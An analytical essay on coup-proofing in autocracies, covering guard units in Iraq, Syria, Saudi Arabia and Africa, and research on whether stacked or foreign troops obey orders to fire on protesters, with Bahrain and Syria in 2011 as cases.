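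The other was the Republican Guard, a small formation based in the capital and older than the regime. Saddam Hussein filled it with Baathists from the army and, increasingly, with men from Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was still only an oversized brigade of mechanized infantry, and Saddam kept it out of the invasion. Then the offensive stalled in the Iranian city of Khorramshahr. The regime put the Guard and a special forces brigade through a hurried course in urban warfare and sent them in, and Iraq took the city on 24 October. Even during that battle, one Guard unit went back to Baghdad to protect the government.

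The Guard had about seven brigades by 1986. On 15 March 1987, Saddam met his commanders and senior party officials, who reportedly discussed whether Iraq's defensive strategy would lose the war. They decided to turn the Guard and other elite units into a force that could attack. The Guard grew to 28 brigades under six commands, each about the size of a division, and went from being a palace guard to being Iraq's main attacking force. Tikrit could not supply nearly that many men, so the regime transferred capable officers and soldiers from the army, drafted college students and took recruits from a variety of communities, whom it had to screen and reward in new ways.

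In August 1990 the Republican Guard led the invasion of Kuwait. Nizar al-Khazraji, then the army's chief of staff, said in an interview years later that he had learned of the invasion only after it began. If so, Saddam could start a war through a chain of command that bypassed his general staff. The story is plausible because the Guard had its own headquarters and, by Quinlivan's account, could mount a corps-sized offensive. But it rests on the word of al-Khazraji, who had fled Iraq by the time of the interview and had good reason to distance himself from a disastrous war.

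The Republican Guard's expansion left Saddam depending on a second large army to protect him from the regular one. He never sent all of it to the front. Its Baghdad Division appears to have stayed in or near the capital throughout the ground war of 1991, when Iraq badly needed good troops elsewhere. After the defeat he formed the Special Republican Guard from battalions of the surviving Guard divisions, reshuffling the men for reliability. The new force protected the leadership from all other units, including the ordinary Republican Guard, and reportedly helped to hide banned weapons and technology from United Nations inspectors.

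### Syria: the brothers' standoff of 1984

Hafez al-Assad divided his protection among several forces, each under a different man. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which began as guards for airfields and important government buildings, mostly around Damascus. General Ali Haydar, who had his own ties to the president, ran the Special Forces. Assad also had a Republican Guard. The Third Armoured Division formally belonged to the army, but its commanders were so close to Assad that it became known as the "anti-coup" division. New T-72 tanks went first to the guard forces around Damascus, then to the First and Third Armoured Divisions, whose older T-62s went to front-line units.

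By 1982 the Defense Companies had four brigades, three of them armoured, and they were the largest force in Damascus. In late 1983 Assad became so ill that many people thought he was dying, and he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted his job. Assad reportedly ordered other forces to converge on the capital. On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in Damascus, supported by parts of the Third Armoured Division. A standoff followed, and on 30 March Rifaat ordered his own brigades into the city in force. He backed down only after the brothers met.

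Recruitment by community also played a part. According to Quinlivan, sheikhs of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite group, were said to have told their followers to leave the Defense Companies during the confrontation. Soldiers recruited through their sheikhs may also leave when the sheikhs tell them to.

In late May, Assad sent Rifaat and a planeload of other senior officers to Moscow until he allowed them to return. The other officers eventually came home, but Rifaat went on to a comfortable exile in Geneva. Assad turned the core of the Defense Companies into an ordinary army division on ordinary pay. Some reservists went back to civilian life, and other men, probably Alawites whom the regime trusted, moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

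Quinlivan presents the crisis as evidence that parallel forces can block a quick seizure of power. They did block one, but the threat came from another parallel force, the Defense Companies, led by the president's brother Rifaat. If the Defense Companies had been Assad's only counterweight, he would have had to rely on the regular army to stop them. The forces that opposed Rifaat recruited largely from the same sect as his, so sect doesn't explain why they opposed him. A better explanation is that they had separate commanders with their own ties to the president.

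### Saudi Arabia: an army of one's own

The Saudi National Guard, once called the White Army, is older than the kingdom's regular army and grew out of the tribal forces that stayed loyal to Ibn Saud in 1929. When Quinlivan wrote, its infantry battalions were still organized by tribe under tribal leaders, while its mechanized brigades had heavier weapons and more training.

The location of the Guard's bases made it a better counterweight. After a defence survey in 1974, the government moved the regular army to expensive new military cities near invasion routes and trouble spots on the country's edges. A separate plan sent part of the Guard to Hufuf to protect oil installations in the Eastern Province, where many of the kingdom's Shia live, and stationed most of its other large units at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il. Quinlivan observes that these garrisons stood between the regular army and the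 capital. They were also well placed to retake the cities that Ibn Saud had once conquered. In an earlier struggle with his half-brother Faisal, King Saud had reportedly threatened to turn the tribes loose because he saw educated city-dwellers as the underlying threat to him. As a further precaution, the air force commonly restricted fuel for training flights, which limited how far a disloyal pilot could fly.

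The Guard also gave one branch of the royal family an army of its own for about half a century. Abdullah, who became king in 2005, had commanded it since the early 1960s, and his son Mutaib later took over. This ended on 4 November 2017, when King Salman dismissed Mutaib. The authorities detained him along with other princes and businessmen in what the government called an anti-corruption campaign, and the Guard did not come to his defence.

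The Guard kept its separate ministry after the purge, and at the end of 2018 the king put Abdullah bin Bandar, a prince close to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, in charge of it. The Guard could still check the regular army, but another branch of the royal family could no longer use it to check the crown prince.

### Coups that fail and coups that nobody attempts

The survival of these three regimes is weak evidence for guard units, as it is for ethnic stacking. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on security forces across countries and years with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed but no less common, and that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

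Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), extends this work. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes the book's data, which cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news stories and memoirs by coup participants. She recorded who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, to identify the forces that could act as counterweights. She limits her conclusions to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States.

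The case studies test two explanations of how a counterweight defeats a coup. The first is that it might make coordination harder. Army commanders can meet one another without arousing suspicion, but they rarely meet the commanders of separate forces, so plotters may have to announce a coup before they know whether the guard will accept it. The second is that it might give some soldiers a reason to resist. The new rulers would have cause to demote or disband the guard, since the ousted leader could use it to return to power, so its members may prefer to fight even if they have little affection for him.

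In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin examined twelve failed coup attempts and four successful ones, and the threat of resistance was far more prominent in them than problems of coordination, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. De Bruin also found only a weak correlation between the strength of a country's military and the success of coups, which makes it less likely that military strength explains her result. Sixteen cases are too few to show how often each mechanism operates, but they suggest that a guard whose members would keep their jobs under a new government offers a ruler little protection, even if it has plenty of tanks.

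A ruler's annual risk of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In a hypothetical example, a ruler without a guard faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his risk is 2%. If a guard cuts the success rate to 30% and the chance of an attempt stays at 4%, his risk falls to 1.2%. But if the army's resentment of the guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in the first year, his risk is 1.8%, only slightly lower than without the guard. If the chance of an attempt rises above 6.7%, the guard increases his risk.

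This distinction clears up an apparent disagreement. Powell (2017) cites several studies, including De Bruin's, as showing that coup-proofing can reduce the likelihood of coups. That fits De Bruin's results if "coups" means successful ones, but not if it includes attempts. Her results also weaken Quinlivan's argument that a strong guard deters skilled officers from trying. He may still be right about guards like Saddam's, because De Bruin's averages include many weaker forces.

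The kind of force appears to matter. When De Bruin analyzed each kind separately, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Her comparison of four rulers only partly fits this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keita in Mali built a militia and fell in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, who had built a presidential guard, fell in 1966. The lack of a statistically significant effect doesn't rule out that guards provoke coups in some countries.

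De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out the reverse explanation for the rise in attempts, which is that rulers may have created the guard units because they already feared a coup. The research on stacking has the same problem. A one-year gap between cause and effect does little to solve it, because rulers can anticipate coup attempts.

In his review of the book, Gutmann wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which he considered consistent with her findings. He asked whether the result for coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. Albrecht is also sceptical in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It found that coups became rarer, but that a ruler's risk of being ousted by one during his extended time in office stayed constant, even in autocracies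 with coup-proofing. Plotters tended to act just after a change of power or when a long-serving ruler had become a lame duck.

Counterweights can also make a failed coup bloodier. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that the risk rises when an armed counterweight is present. Soldiers with strong reasons to resist a coup help protect the ruler, but their resistance may also prolong the fighting. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

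### Buying time at the palace

Presidential guards have a more specific task than other counterweights, which is to keep plotters from capturing the ruler. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, about half of which succeeded. With other factors held at typical values, his model gives plotters an 84% chance of success if they capture the leader and about 25% if they don't. A presidential guard outside the army's command cuts the estimated chance of capture from 56% to 28%.

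Two of his cases show the difference a guard can make. In South Vietnam in November 1960, rebel troops took Saigon's army headquarters, airport and broadcasting stations, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace until loyal divisions arrived from outside the city. In August 1975, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a loyal militia of 30,000 men but no dedicated guard at his house. Soldiers broke in and killed him while other rebels kept the militia in its bases. A guard that can hold out until help comes doesn't have to defeat a coup by itself. Diem was overthrown three years after the first coup attempt, when generals surrounded Saigon and no loyal divisions came to stop them.

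The estimate on capture has an important limit. Matthews left out attempts in which the presidential guard itself took part, along with those that happened while the leader was abroad. That makes sense if the purpose is to measure how well guards fight, but a ruler deciding whether to create one also has to consider that it might turn on him. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a disloyal guard always captures the ruler, and let g be the share of attempts in which the guard takes part. The overall chance of capture is then

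g + 0.28 × (1 − g).

This reaches the 56% faced by rulers without guards when g is about 0.39. By this measure, a guard is worth having unless it joins well over a third of the coup attempts against its ruler. The calculation assumes that having a guard doesn't change the number of attempts, so it overstates the guard's value if the guard's commander would not have had the means to seize power without it.

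### Generals and majors

A counterweight may also work better against some plotters than others. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) divided coups in the Middle East and North Africa into those led by elite officers and those led by combat officers. According to a summary by King's College London, elite officers are members of the political elite in authoritarian regimes, while combat officers hold junior and middle ranks. They found that counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence were more effective at preventing coups by elite officers, while higher social spending reduced the risk from combat officers.

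They treat counterbalancing as a way to make coordination harder for plotters, which may explain the difference. A general commands through other people, so he needs several subordinates and perhaps the heads of other services to go along with him, and a separate guard adds another commander to whom he cannot give orders. A major with an armoured battalion can drive to the radio station with the men he sees every day. He also has less to lose, and he may share ordinary people's grievances about prices or wages, which would help explain why social spending makes a difference.

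De Bruin's finding that resistance matters more than coordination is compatible with Albrecht and Eibl's result. Her case studies concern coups that had already begun, whereas barriers to coordination would mostly act earlier, by stopping plots before they become attempts and enter the data. Albrecht and Eibl's result is harder to reconcile with her finding that counterbalancing does not reduce attempts overall. Counterbalancing may deter generals but provoke majors, leaving the total almost unchanged. Or the Middle East, with its large and well-funded guards, may differ from the rest of the world.

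In their data, political liberalization also had opposite effects on the two groups, lowering the risk of coups by combat officers but making elite officers more likely to attempt them.

### Guards that overthrew their rulers

A counterweight guard has heavy weapons, barracks near the palace and no general above it who could countermand an order to arrest the president, all of which would help it stage a coup. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the head of the Iraqi regime's only security agency, almost overthrew the government despite poor organization and little political support. The regime then created more agencies so that they could watch one another.

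Niger's presidential guard succeeded fifty years later. On 26 July 2023 its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, and 350 of his men blockaded the palace of the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. McCullough and Sandor (2024) argue in *How a mutiny became a(nother) coup* that it looked like a mutiny at first. Other commanders could have moved quickly to end the blockade, but that night officers from across the security forces announced a coup on national television. The army's command endorsed it the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. The guard already held the president, so any rescue would have meant a battle in the middle of the capital that put his life at risk.

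Bazoum inherited Tchiani as commander of his guard. According to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, the general was loyal to the previous president. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, says that Bazoum had moved to replace two senior generals and reportedly planned to replace Tchiani as well. Tchiani therefore had reason to think he would lose his position if Bazoum stayed in power, whereas in De Bruin's theory, guards resist coups because they expect to lose theirs if the ruler falls.

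That explains the guard's conduct better than the army's. The Conversation described the coup as the work of one part of the military acting against the interests of the armed forces as a whole, and predicted more volatility afterwards than in countries where the whole military had backed a takeover. McCullough and Sandor look to the politics of counterinsurgency and foreign military partnerships to explain the wider support for the coup, and criticize accounts that rely on patronage alone.

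A month later, the commander of Gabon's guard, General Brice Oligui Nguema, deposed President Ali Bongo. The plotters annulled the election of 26 August, dissolved the state's institutions and sent Bongo into retirement. Bongo had been in poor health since 2018, as Gaulme (2023) notes, and the main losers from the coup were his wife Sylvia and his son Noureddin. Oligui had taken over the guard under Bongo himself, so an inherited commander can't explain this coup. It does fit Albrecht's pattern of coups against lame ducks, because Bongo was ailing and his election was discredited. A guard that depends on one president has to think about his departure, and Oligui may have preferred to take power himself before Bongo's family did.

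The Institute for Security Studies' *Are civil-military relations spurring recent coups in West Africa?* also lists cases before 2023 that presidential guards instigated: Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, the Gambia in 2014 and Burkina Faso in 2015. The list is too broad, because in Mali the mutineers came from an army garrison outside the capital, and the president's guard opposed them and later attempted a counter-coup. Burkina Faso is a much better example. A popular uprising drove out President Blaise Compaoré in 2014 but left his guard in place. In September 2015, days after an official commission recommended disbanding it, the guard detained the interim president and prime minister. Army units marched on the capital, and the coup collapsed within about a week.

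### Guards that fought for them

Benin's guard faced the same kind of choice on 7 December 2025 and defended the president. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) attributes the coup attempt to members of the Special Forces Group, which Benin had built up to fight jihadists in the north. The plotters seized the television station, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. According to the government's account in Vanguard's *'Several' deaths in thwarted Benin coup* (2025), the Republican Guard fought them at Talon's residence, with casualties on both sides. The army then surrounded the base the plotters had used, and Nigeria and a regional bloc of West African states helped with air strikes on it. As in Saigon in 1960, the guard kept the plotters from capturing the president while other forces defeated them.

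Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes group Niger's guard with the special forces and counterterrorism units behind other recent coups in the region. They argue that governments and foreign partners gave these units resources and prestige but neglected the institutions that should oversee them, until the units came to believe they could act where politicians could not. This explains well who has the means and confidence to seize power, but not why one elite force in Benin attacked the president while another defended him. The difference may lie in the chain of command. The special forces had been fighting a frustrating war in the north, whereas the Republican Guard's position depended on the presidency.

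In the newest case, at the end of August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace and an air base in Niamey, Niger's capital. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites unnamed security and diplomatic sources who told the news agency AFP that the presidential guard drove the attackers back from the palace and retook the base with Russian help. The same guard had overthrown Bazoum in 2023 and installed the government it was now defending, which was led by the guard's former commander. In both years the guard acted against the people who threatened its position, and it was evidently not loyal to the office of president.

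Most of these episodes fit that pattern. In Saigon, in Benin, and in Niger in 2026, guards fought outsiders who would probably have displaced them. In Niger in 2023, the guard turned on a government that threatened to replace its commander, and in Burkina Faso it turned on one that threatened to disband it. Gabon fits less well, because the danger to its guard lay in what might follow an ailing president, and there was no known plan to remove its commander. The sample also exaggerates how often a threatened guard rebels, because a rebellion makes the news and a commander's quiet acceptance of dismissal rarely does.

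Prince Mutaib's dismissal was one of the few quiet cases to attract attention. Mohammed bin Salman had been defence minister since 2015, and a few months before he moved against Mutaib he had replaced the powerful prince who ran the interior ministry. A National Guard commander who considered resisting would have faced the army and the security services. Hafez al-Assad likewise had the Special Forces and the Republican Guard in Damascus before he sent his brother abroad. Bazoum reportedly planned to replace Tchiani without a comparable force in the capital willing to fight for him.

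## Whether chosen loyalists obey orders to use force

The guards in these episodes faced armed rivals or a ruler who threatened their position. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd are in a different situation, because protesters usually have no tanks and no plan to disband the soldiers' unit, and some may be the soldiers' neighbours. Refusing such an order is a form of defection, and it is the military act most like an approver's refusal.

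In *Endgames*, which compares how Arab armies responded to six uprisings in 2011, Bou Nassif comes close to calling it an iron law that no autocracy gives way to democracy while its armed forces remain cohesive and loyal. The uprisings had similar grievances and mostly peaceful crowds of similar size, but the armies responded differently. Forces in Syria and Bahrain killed protesters to save their rulers, the militaries of Egypt and Tunisia held back, and those of Libya and Yemen split. Bou Nassif attributes the difference to how each ruler had protected himself against coups.

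### Why a stacked force might shoot

Rulers rely on kinship, shared benefits and fear of revenge to stop favoured soldiers from plotting against them. The same factors could make those soldiers willing to shoot at a crowd from another community, especially since they would have few relatives in it.

Eva Bellin gave an early version of the argument in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004). She distinguished institutionalized security forces, which promote on merit and follow their own rules, from patrimonial ones, in which careers depend on kinship and personal favour. Officers in a patrimonial force have more reason to repress because they expect to lose everything along with their patron, while those in an institutionalized force can imagine keeping their careers under a new government.

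Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) separates two ways of securing loyalty that Bellin's patrimonial category combines. A ruler can reward and punish soldiers individually, or he can favour a whole ethnic group. Individual incentives work only while soldiers think the ruler will stay in power, so they can fail when a rebellion is strong. Favouring a group should keep its soldiers loyal more reliably, but it gives the others a reason to leave. On this argument, a stacked army should divide along ethnic lines, with the excluded soldiers defecting and the favoured ones fighting on.

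Bou Nassif argues that whether rank affects officers' loyalty depends on how the ruler secures it. He expects officers from the ruler's group to stay loyal, whether they are generals or lieutenants, when the ruler relies on a shared identity. When the ruler mainly enriches his generals, junior officers get little, and the army may split between generations. Guard units and militarized police tend to unite regular officers in dislike of these rivals. Bou Nassif accepts that counterbalancing the army with such forces works against coups, but expects it to encourage defection during an uprising.

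Bou Nassif partly disagrees with Sheena Greitens, who studied secret police in East Asia. She argues that no ruler can build a security apparatus that is ideal against both coups and popular unrest. A ruler who fears coups builds fragmented forces recruited from a narrow group, while unrest calls for unified forces recruited broadly, which know the population better. Bou Nassif replies that some methods work against both threats. In 2011, Arab rulers had to persuade soldiers from poor and lower-middle-class families to shoot people who were protesting against economic policies that had hurt the soldiers too. In his account, the rulers succeeded where they could appeal to an aversion they shared with their soldiers, such as hostility towards another sect.

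*Unconditional Loyalty* (Alsaadi, 2025) makes the boldest claim, based on autocracies in which an ethnic minority rules and excludes a single majority group. According to the summary *A Century-Spanning Comparison (1900–2015)*, Alsaadi found that these regimes lasted twice as long as other autocracies and attributed this to the minority's fear of majority rule, which makes its loyalty largely unconditional. If so, soldiers from the ruling minority should keep obeying even when the ruler is in serious trouble.

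### Pay, organization, crowds and the expected winner

Soldiers may obey or refuse for reasons that have little to do with ethnicity. Hungry, unpaid conscripts have less reason to risk their lives, and less to lose by disobeying, than well-paid ones. Officers generally want to keep their force united, so they may avoid giving an order that they expect half their men to disobey. Many also consider policing beneath them. In Tunisia, the army resented being called out against the riots of 1978 and 1984 but obeyed both times. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) attributes this to the army being well funded at the time and mostly leaving crowd control to a militarized police. Tunisia's next president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. In 2011 the first units to defect were those least equipped for the crowds they faced.

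The size of a protest can also affect whether soldiers obey. After the Arab uprisings, Bellin gave size more weight than she had before, because killing thousands of people damages an army's discipline and reputation far more than dispersing a few hundred. A large crowd is also more likely to include soldiers' relatives. But if the 2011 protests were of similar size, as Bou Nassif says, size does little to explain why Arab armies responded differently.

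Soldiers' expectations about who would win turned out to be the most important explanation for Syria. Dworschak draws on earlier work by Terence Lee and others, who argue that soldiers desert a government when they think it will lose. Foreign allies influence that judgment. In East Germany in 1989, large-scale defections followed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene.

A simple model shows how this differs from loyalty to a group. Let p be the chance that the ruler survives. A soldier who fires gains w if the ruler survives and suffers a punishment r if he falls. A soldier who refuses suffers a punishment q if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. Firing is the better choice for him if

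p × w − (1 − p) × r > −p × q, or p > r ÷ (r + w + q).

With invented values of 2 for w and 4 each for r and q, he fires only if he thinks the ruler has more than a 40% chance of surviving. A man already notorious for repression has a lower threshold, because the opposition will punish him anyway and one more shooting adds little to r.

Now suppose that his whole community would suffer a loss of 20 if the ruler fell, whether or not he had fired. That loss gives him a reason to fire only if firing could help save the ruler, as it might if he commands a brigade. Say the ruler's chance of surviving is 30% if the commander refuses and 40% if he obeys. Obeying then reduces his community's expected loss by 2 (0.1 × 20), which is enough to make him fire. If the ruler's chance is 30% either way, the commander refuses.

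In this model, fear for their group motivates soldiers only while they believe the regime can be saved. The model leaves out honour, hatred and loyalty to comrades, which may keep real soldiers fighting even when they expect the regime to fall. It does explain why the same officer could reasonably obey a brutal order one year and go home in another.

### Defections across countries

Research on African armies gives the most direct test of whether stacking prevents defection. *The Efficacy of Ethnic Stacking* (Julien Morency-Laflamme and Theodore McLauchlin, 2019) examines uprisings in Africa. *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023) cites it and several studies of the Arab uprisings for the conclusion that ethnically divided forces are more likely to respond to mass protests with violence, but also more likely to suffer defections and splits. Both can happen in the same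 army if its favoured soldiers shoot and its excluded ones leave, as McLauchlin's theory predicts.

In Togo, the favoured soldiers were enough to keep the ruler in power. The appendix to *Unconditional Loyalty* puts the Kabyè, the northern group of President Gnassingbé Eyadéma, at about 10% of the population and reports that they held most high-ranking posts. Morency-Laflamme's *Weathering the Storm* uses the country to study how a ruler's military policy affects the chance that civil resistance will lead soldiers to defect. Strikes and demonstrations forced Eyadéma to accept a transitional government in 1991, but his troops seized its prime minister. In January 1993, security forces fired on demonstrators in the capital. Eyadéma stayed in power until he died in 2005, and the army then installed his son.

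In *Military Loyalty and the Failure of Democratization in Africa*, Harkness approached the question through term limits. A president who defies the limit can expect protests and needs soldiers willing to contain them. Harkness argues that an ethnic army gives him the confidence to stay, while a president without one has more reason to leave. This is indirect evidence of obedience, because a president may stay without any soldier having to fire if the opposition expects soldiers to shoot or is too weak to mount large protests.

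Alsaadi's evidence on regime survival is also indirect. The appendix starts with 355 authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Alsaadi classes a regime as a minority autocracy if it recruited its forces ethnically and its dominant group made up less than 45% of the ethnically relevant population. Of the 71 that qualified, 17 excluded a single, relatively united majority. These 17 include apartheid South Africa, Syria, Bahrain, Togo, and Liberia under the Americo-Liberians, who were about 2% of the population.

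All 71 practised ethnic recruitment by definition, so comparing the 17 with the rest can't isolate the effect of stacking. The comparison concerns what happens when a stacked minority faces one large excluded group. A regime's long survival is also weak evidence of how its soldiers will behave when it ends. White rule in South Africa and mainlander rule in Taiwan both ended through political reform, without the security forces fighting to the end to preserve them.

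Measuring disloyalty is a problem throughout this research. Dworschak counts only forces that openly side with the opposition, so his data would omit a battalion that makes excuses to stay in its barracks. Scholars have long argued that nonviolent campaigns win over more soldiers than violent ones, but *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence as limited and mixed, partly because researchers lump together different kinds of disloyalty.

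Soldiers ordered to fire are also a biased sample, because a ruler tends to send the units he trusts. The number who obeyed is therefore weak evidence of what soldiers in other units would have done.

### When dividing the forces backfires

In an earlier study, Marianne Dahl found that counterbalancing made defections more likely, which she attributed to grievances among soldiers and the difficulty of monitoring many separate units. Philipp Lutscher, in another earlier study, found that defections were most common at low and high levels of counterbalancing and least common in between.

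Dworschak suspected that these studies were mixing two reasons for dividing armed forces: to prevent coups and to let each force specialize. He calls the second "differentiation". India, for example, faces little risk of a coup but has many separate forces, so that some can specialize in fighting Pakistan and others in fighting insurgents. He expected differentiation to reduce defection, because well-equipped specialists are more likely to win and soldiers prefer the winning side.

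He measured division with the index

2√j + Σs²,

where j is the number of ground forces and s is each force's share of all personnel. A country with one force scores 3. Two forces of equal size score about 3.3, while two forces split nine to one score about 3.6. The uneven pair scores higher because a small force next to a large one is probably a specialist rather than a counterweight. He then combined the index with a measure of coup risk based on the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and recent coups.

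The data cover 144 campaigns in 91 countries from 1981 to 2006. In a country with very low coup risk and otherwise typical characteristics, raising the index from 3 to 5 cut the predicted probability of a defection in a given year from 76% to 14%. But at very high coup risk, there was an 83% probability that more division meant more defection.

His coefficients imply that the effect changes direction at a coup-risk score of about 2.6 (0.581 ÷ 0.227), well above the average of 0.05. So in a typical country in his sample, dividing the forces went with fewer defections, and Bou Nassif's warning about counterbalancing would apply mainly to regimes that seriously fear coups, which are also the most likely to build guard units to check the army.

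The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. The 76% prediction is far above the 22% of recorded campaign-years that had a defection because it describes an unusual country, with a single ground force and almost no danger of a coup. For more than a third of the campaign-years, the original data did not record whether anyone had defected, so the model estimated those outcomes. Dworschak reports that the results held when he excluded them.

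Two of his control variables bear on the rival explanations. Countries with higher military spending had fewer defections, which fits the argument about pay, although the money may have been spent on equipment instead. The odds of a defection were about four times as high for campaigns with foreign support (e^1.431 ≈ 4.2). Soldiers may take foreign support as a sign that the campaign will win, or foreign governments may prefer to back movements that soldiers are already joining. Foreign support for the regime had no clear effect.

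Some soldiers who leave start their own rebellions instead of joining an existing movement. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes McLauchlin's conclusion, from later work, that personalist rulers are especially likely to face rebellions by groups that split from their own armies. When a ruler has made a coup nearly impossible, civil war may be the main alternative for discontented officers.

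### Foreign recruits

A ruler who doubts that his own people will shoot one another can hire foreigners. Scholars use "legionnaires" for foreigners who serve in a state's regular forces under its chain of command, unlike mercenaries or private contractors. Legionnaires have no relatives in the crowd and no base of support for a coup, and they depend on the government for their pay and often their right to stay. In these ways, recruiting foreigners is an extreme form of ethnic stacking, except that a foreigner may be able to go home if the ruler falls.

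Mehrl and Escribà-Folch studied autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2% of country-years, and having foreigners in the forces was associated with a reduction of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points. New mass uprisings began in 3.6% of country-years, and foreign recruits were associated with a reduction of about 2.7 points after controlling for other differences. They interpret the reduction in uprisings as deterrence, with people staying at home because they expect the foreigners to shoot. When protest campaigns did occur, regimes with foreign recruits repressed them more. The results were not statistically significant at the usual threshold in some of their alternative models.

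Recruiting foreigners can also anger the soldiers already in the army, who may see the recruits as competitors for pay and promotion. In *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) studied 8,087 country-years between 1948 and 2015. They define a mutiny as a collective revolt by soldiers who want something changed but are not trying to seize power. Starting to recruit foreigners was associated with a rise of 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points in the probability of a mutiny. This roughly doubled the risk, since mutinies occurred in about 3.4% of country-years. They found no similar rise in coup attempts.

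Their example is Uganda under Idi Amin, whose army eventually consisted mostly of foreigners, many from Sudan and Zaire. As he sidelined and killed soldiers from rival groups, fighting and mutinies broke out in the barracks. But when officers tried to overthrow him in 1974 and briefly captured Kampala, his personal guard, under a commander from Zaire, and a regiment led by a Sudanese officer helped defeat them.

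Once foreigners were in place, they appeared to reduce some kinds of discontent. The table shows the change in the probability of a mutiny, in percentage points, associated with each event.

| Event | Without foreign recruits | With foreign recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Civil conflict | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Conflict with another state | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Mass protest | +2.5 | +2.5 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference for wars fits the idea that foreigners take over dangerous or hated tasks, which gives local soldiers less reason to mutiny. The estimate for protests, the case that matters most here, is the same in both columns. Escribà-Folch and colleagues treat it with caution because few countries had foreign recruits and mass protests at the same time. If foreign recruits deter protests, as the earlier study suggests, there will be few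 chances to observe how they and local soldiers respond to them.

Neither study measures how many foreigners served or what they did. A country counts as recruiting foreigners if its policy brought in at least 100, so a hundred pilots and ten thousand riot police are coded the same way. The finding on mutinies also depends on only 43 cases in which a country began recruiting foreigners, and Escribà-Folch and colleagues warn that a few new cases could change it.

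### Bahrain and Syria in 2011

Before the uprising began, Bahrain had kept the people most likely to refuse orders out of its security forces. The country's population is about 70% Shia, according to Alsaadi's appendix, but its Sunni royal family excluded Shia from the army, police and intelligence services. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch trace this policy and the accompanying recruitment of foreigners largely to a coup attempt in 1981 and an uprising in the mid-1990s. The foreign recruits lived in separate compounds and met ordinary Bahrainis mainly while policing them.

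When a mostly Shia crowd occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Bahrain's capital in February 2011, the government sent police to clear it, and then troops. Migrants from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led the crackdown, according to a source that Mehrl and Escribà-Folch quote. The protesters returned, and their numbers grew over the next few weeks. Troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates entered the country on 14 March, and the authorities cleared the roundabout within days. No significant part of the security forces defected. After the uprising, Bahrain sought up to 2,500 more riot police, instructors and guards from Pakistan.

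Bahrain fits the theory of stacking well, but the other explanations predict the same result. Bahrain could pay its forces, and Saudi support gave the police good reason to expect the monarchy to survive. So the case doesn't show whether its Sunni recruits would have stayed loyal if they had believed the king was about to lose.

Syria had a conscript army, so it could not keep its Sunni majority out of it. Alawites had dominated the officer corps since the purges of the 1960s, but most conscripts were Sunni, like most of the protesters. The government therefore relied most on the Fourth Armoured Division, led in practice by the president's brother Maher al-Assad, along with the Republican Guard, the special forces, the intelligence agencies and pro-government gangs. Commanders kept many ordinary units away from the protests, or confined soldiers to base and broke up formations so that trusted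 officers and men could serve together.

Ordinary conscripts also received orders to shoot. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 60 defectors for *By All Means Necessary*, published in December 2011. The defectors described standing orders to stop the protests by any means, and about half reported direct orders to fire on protesters or bystanders. Many had feared that security agents would shoot them if they refused. Their accounts are good evidence of the orders, but because they had left, they could not show how many of their comrades obeyed willingly.

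Most of the deserters were Sunni conscripts and junior officers. Some went home or abroad, while others formed the armed groups that became known as the Free Syrian Army. Holger Albrecht and Kevin Koehler attribute the desertions to moral grievances and fear. Some soldiers left because they thought the killing was wrong, a motive that theories of group interest overlook.

The defections hurt the army badly, but it did not collapse. Soldiers mostly left alone or in small groups, and no large formation crossed to the opposition intact. This is roughly the split McLauchlin's theory predicts, but many Sunni officers stayed for years, so exclusion by sect did not determine who left. These officers had salaries, army housing and families the security agencies could target, and the government still had a good chance of winning.

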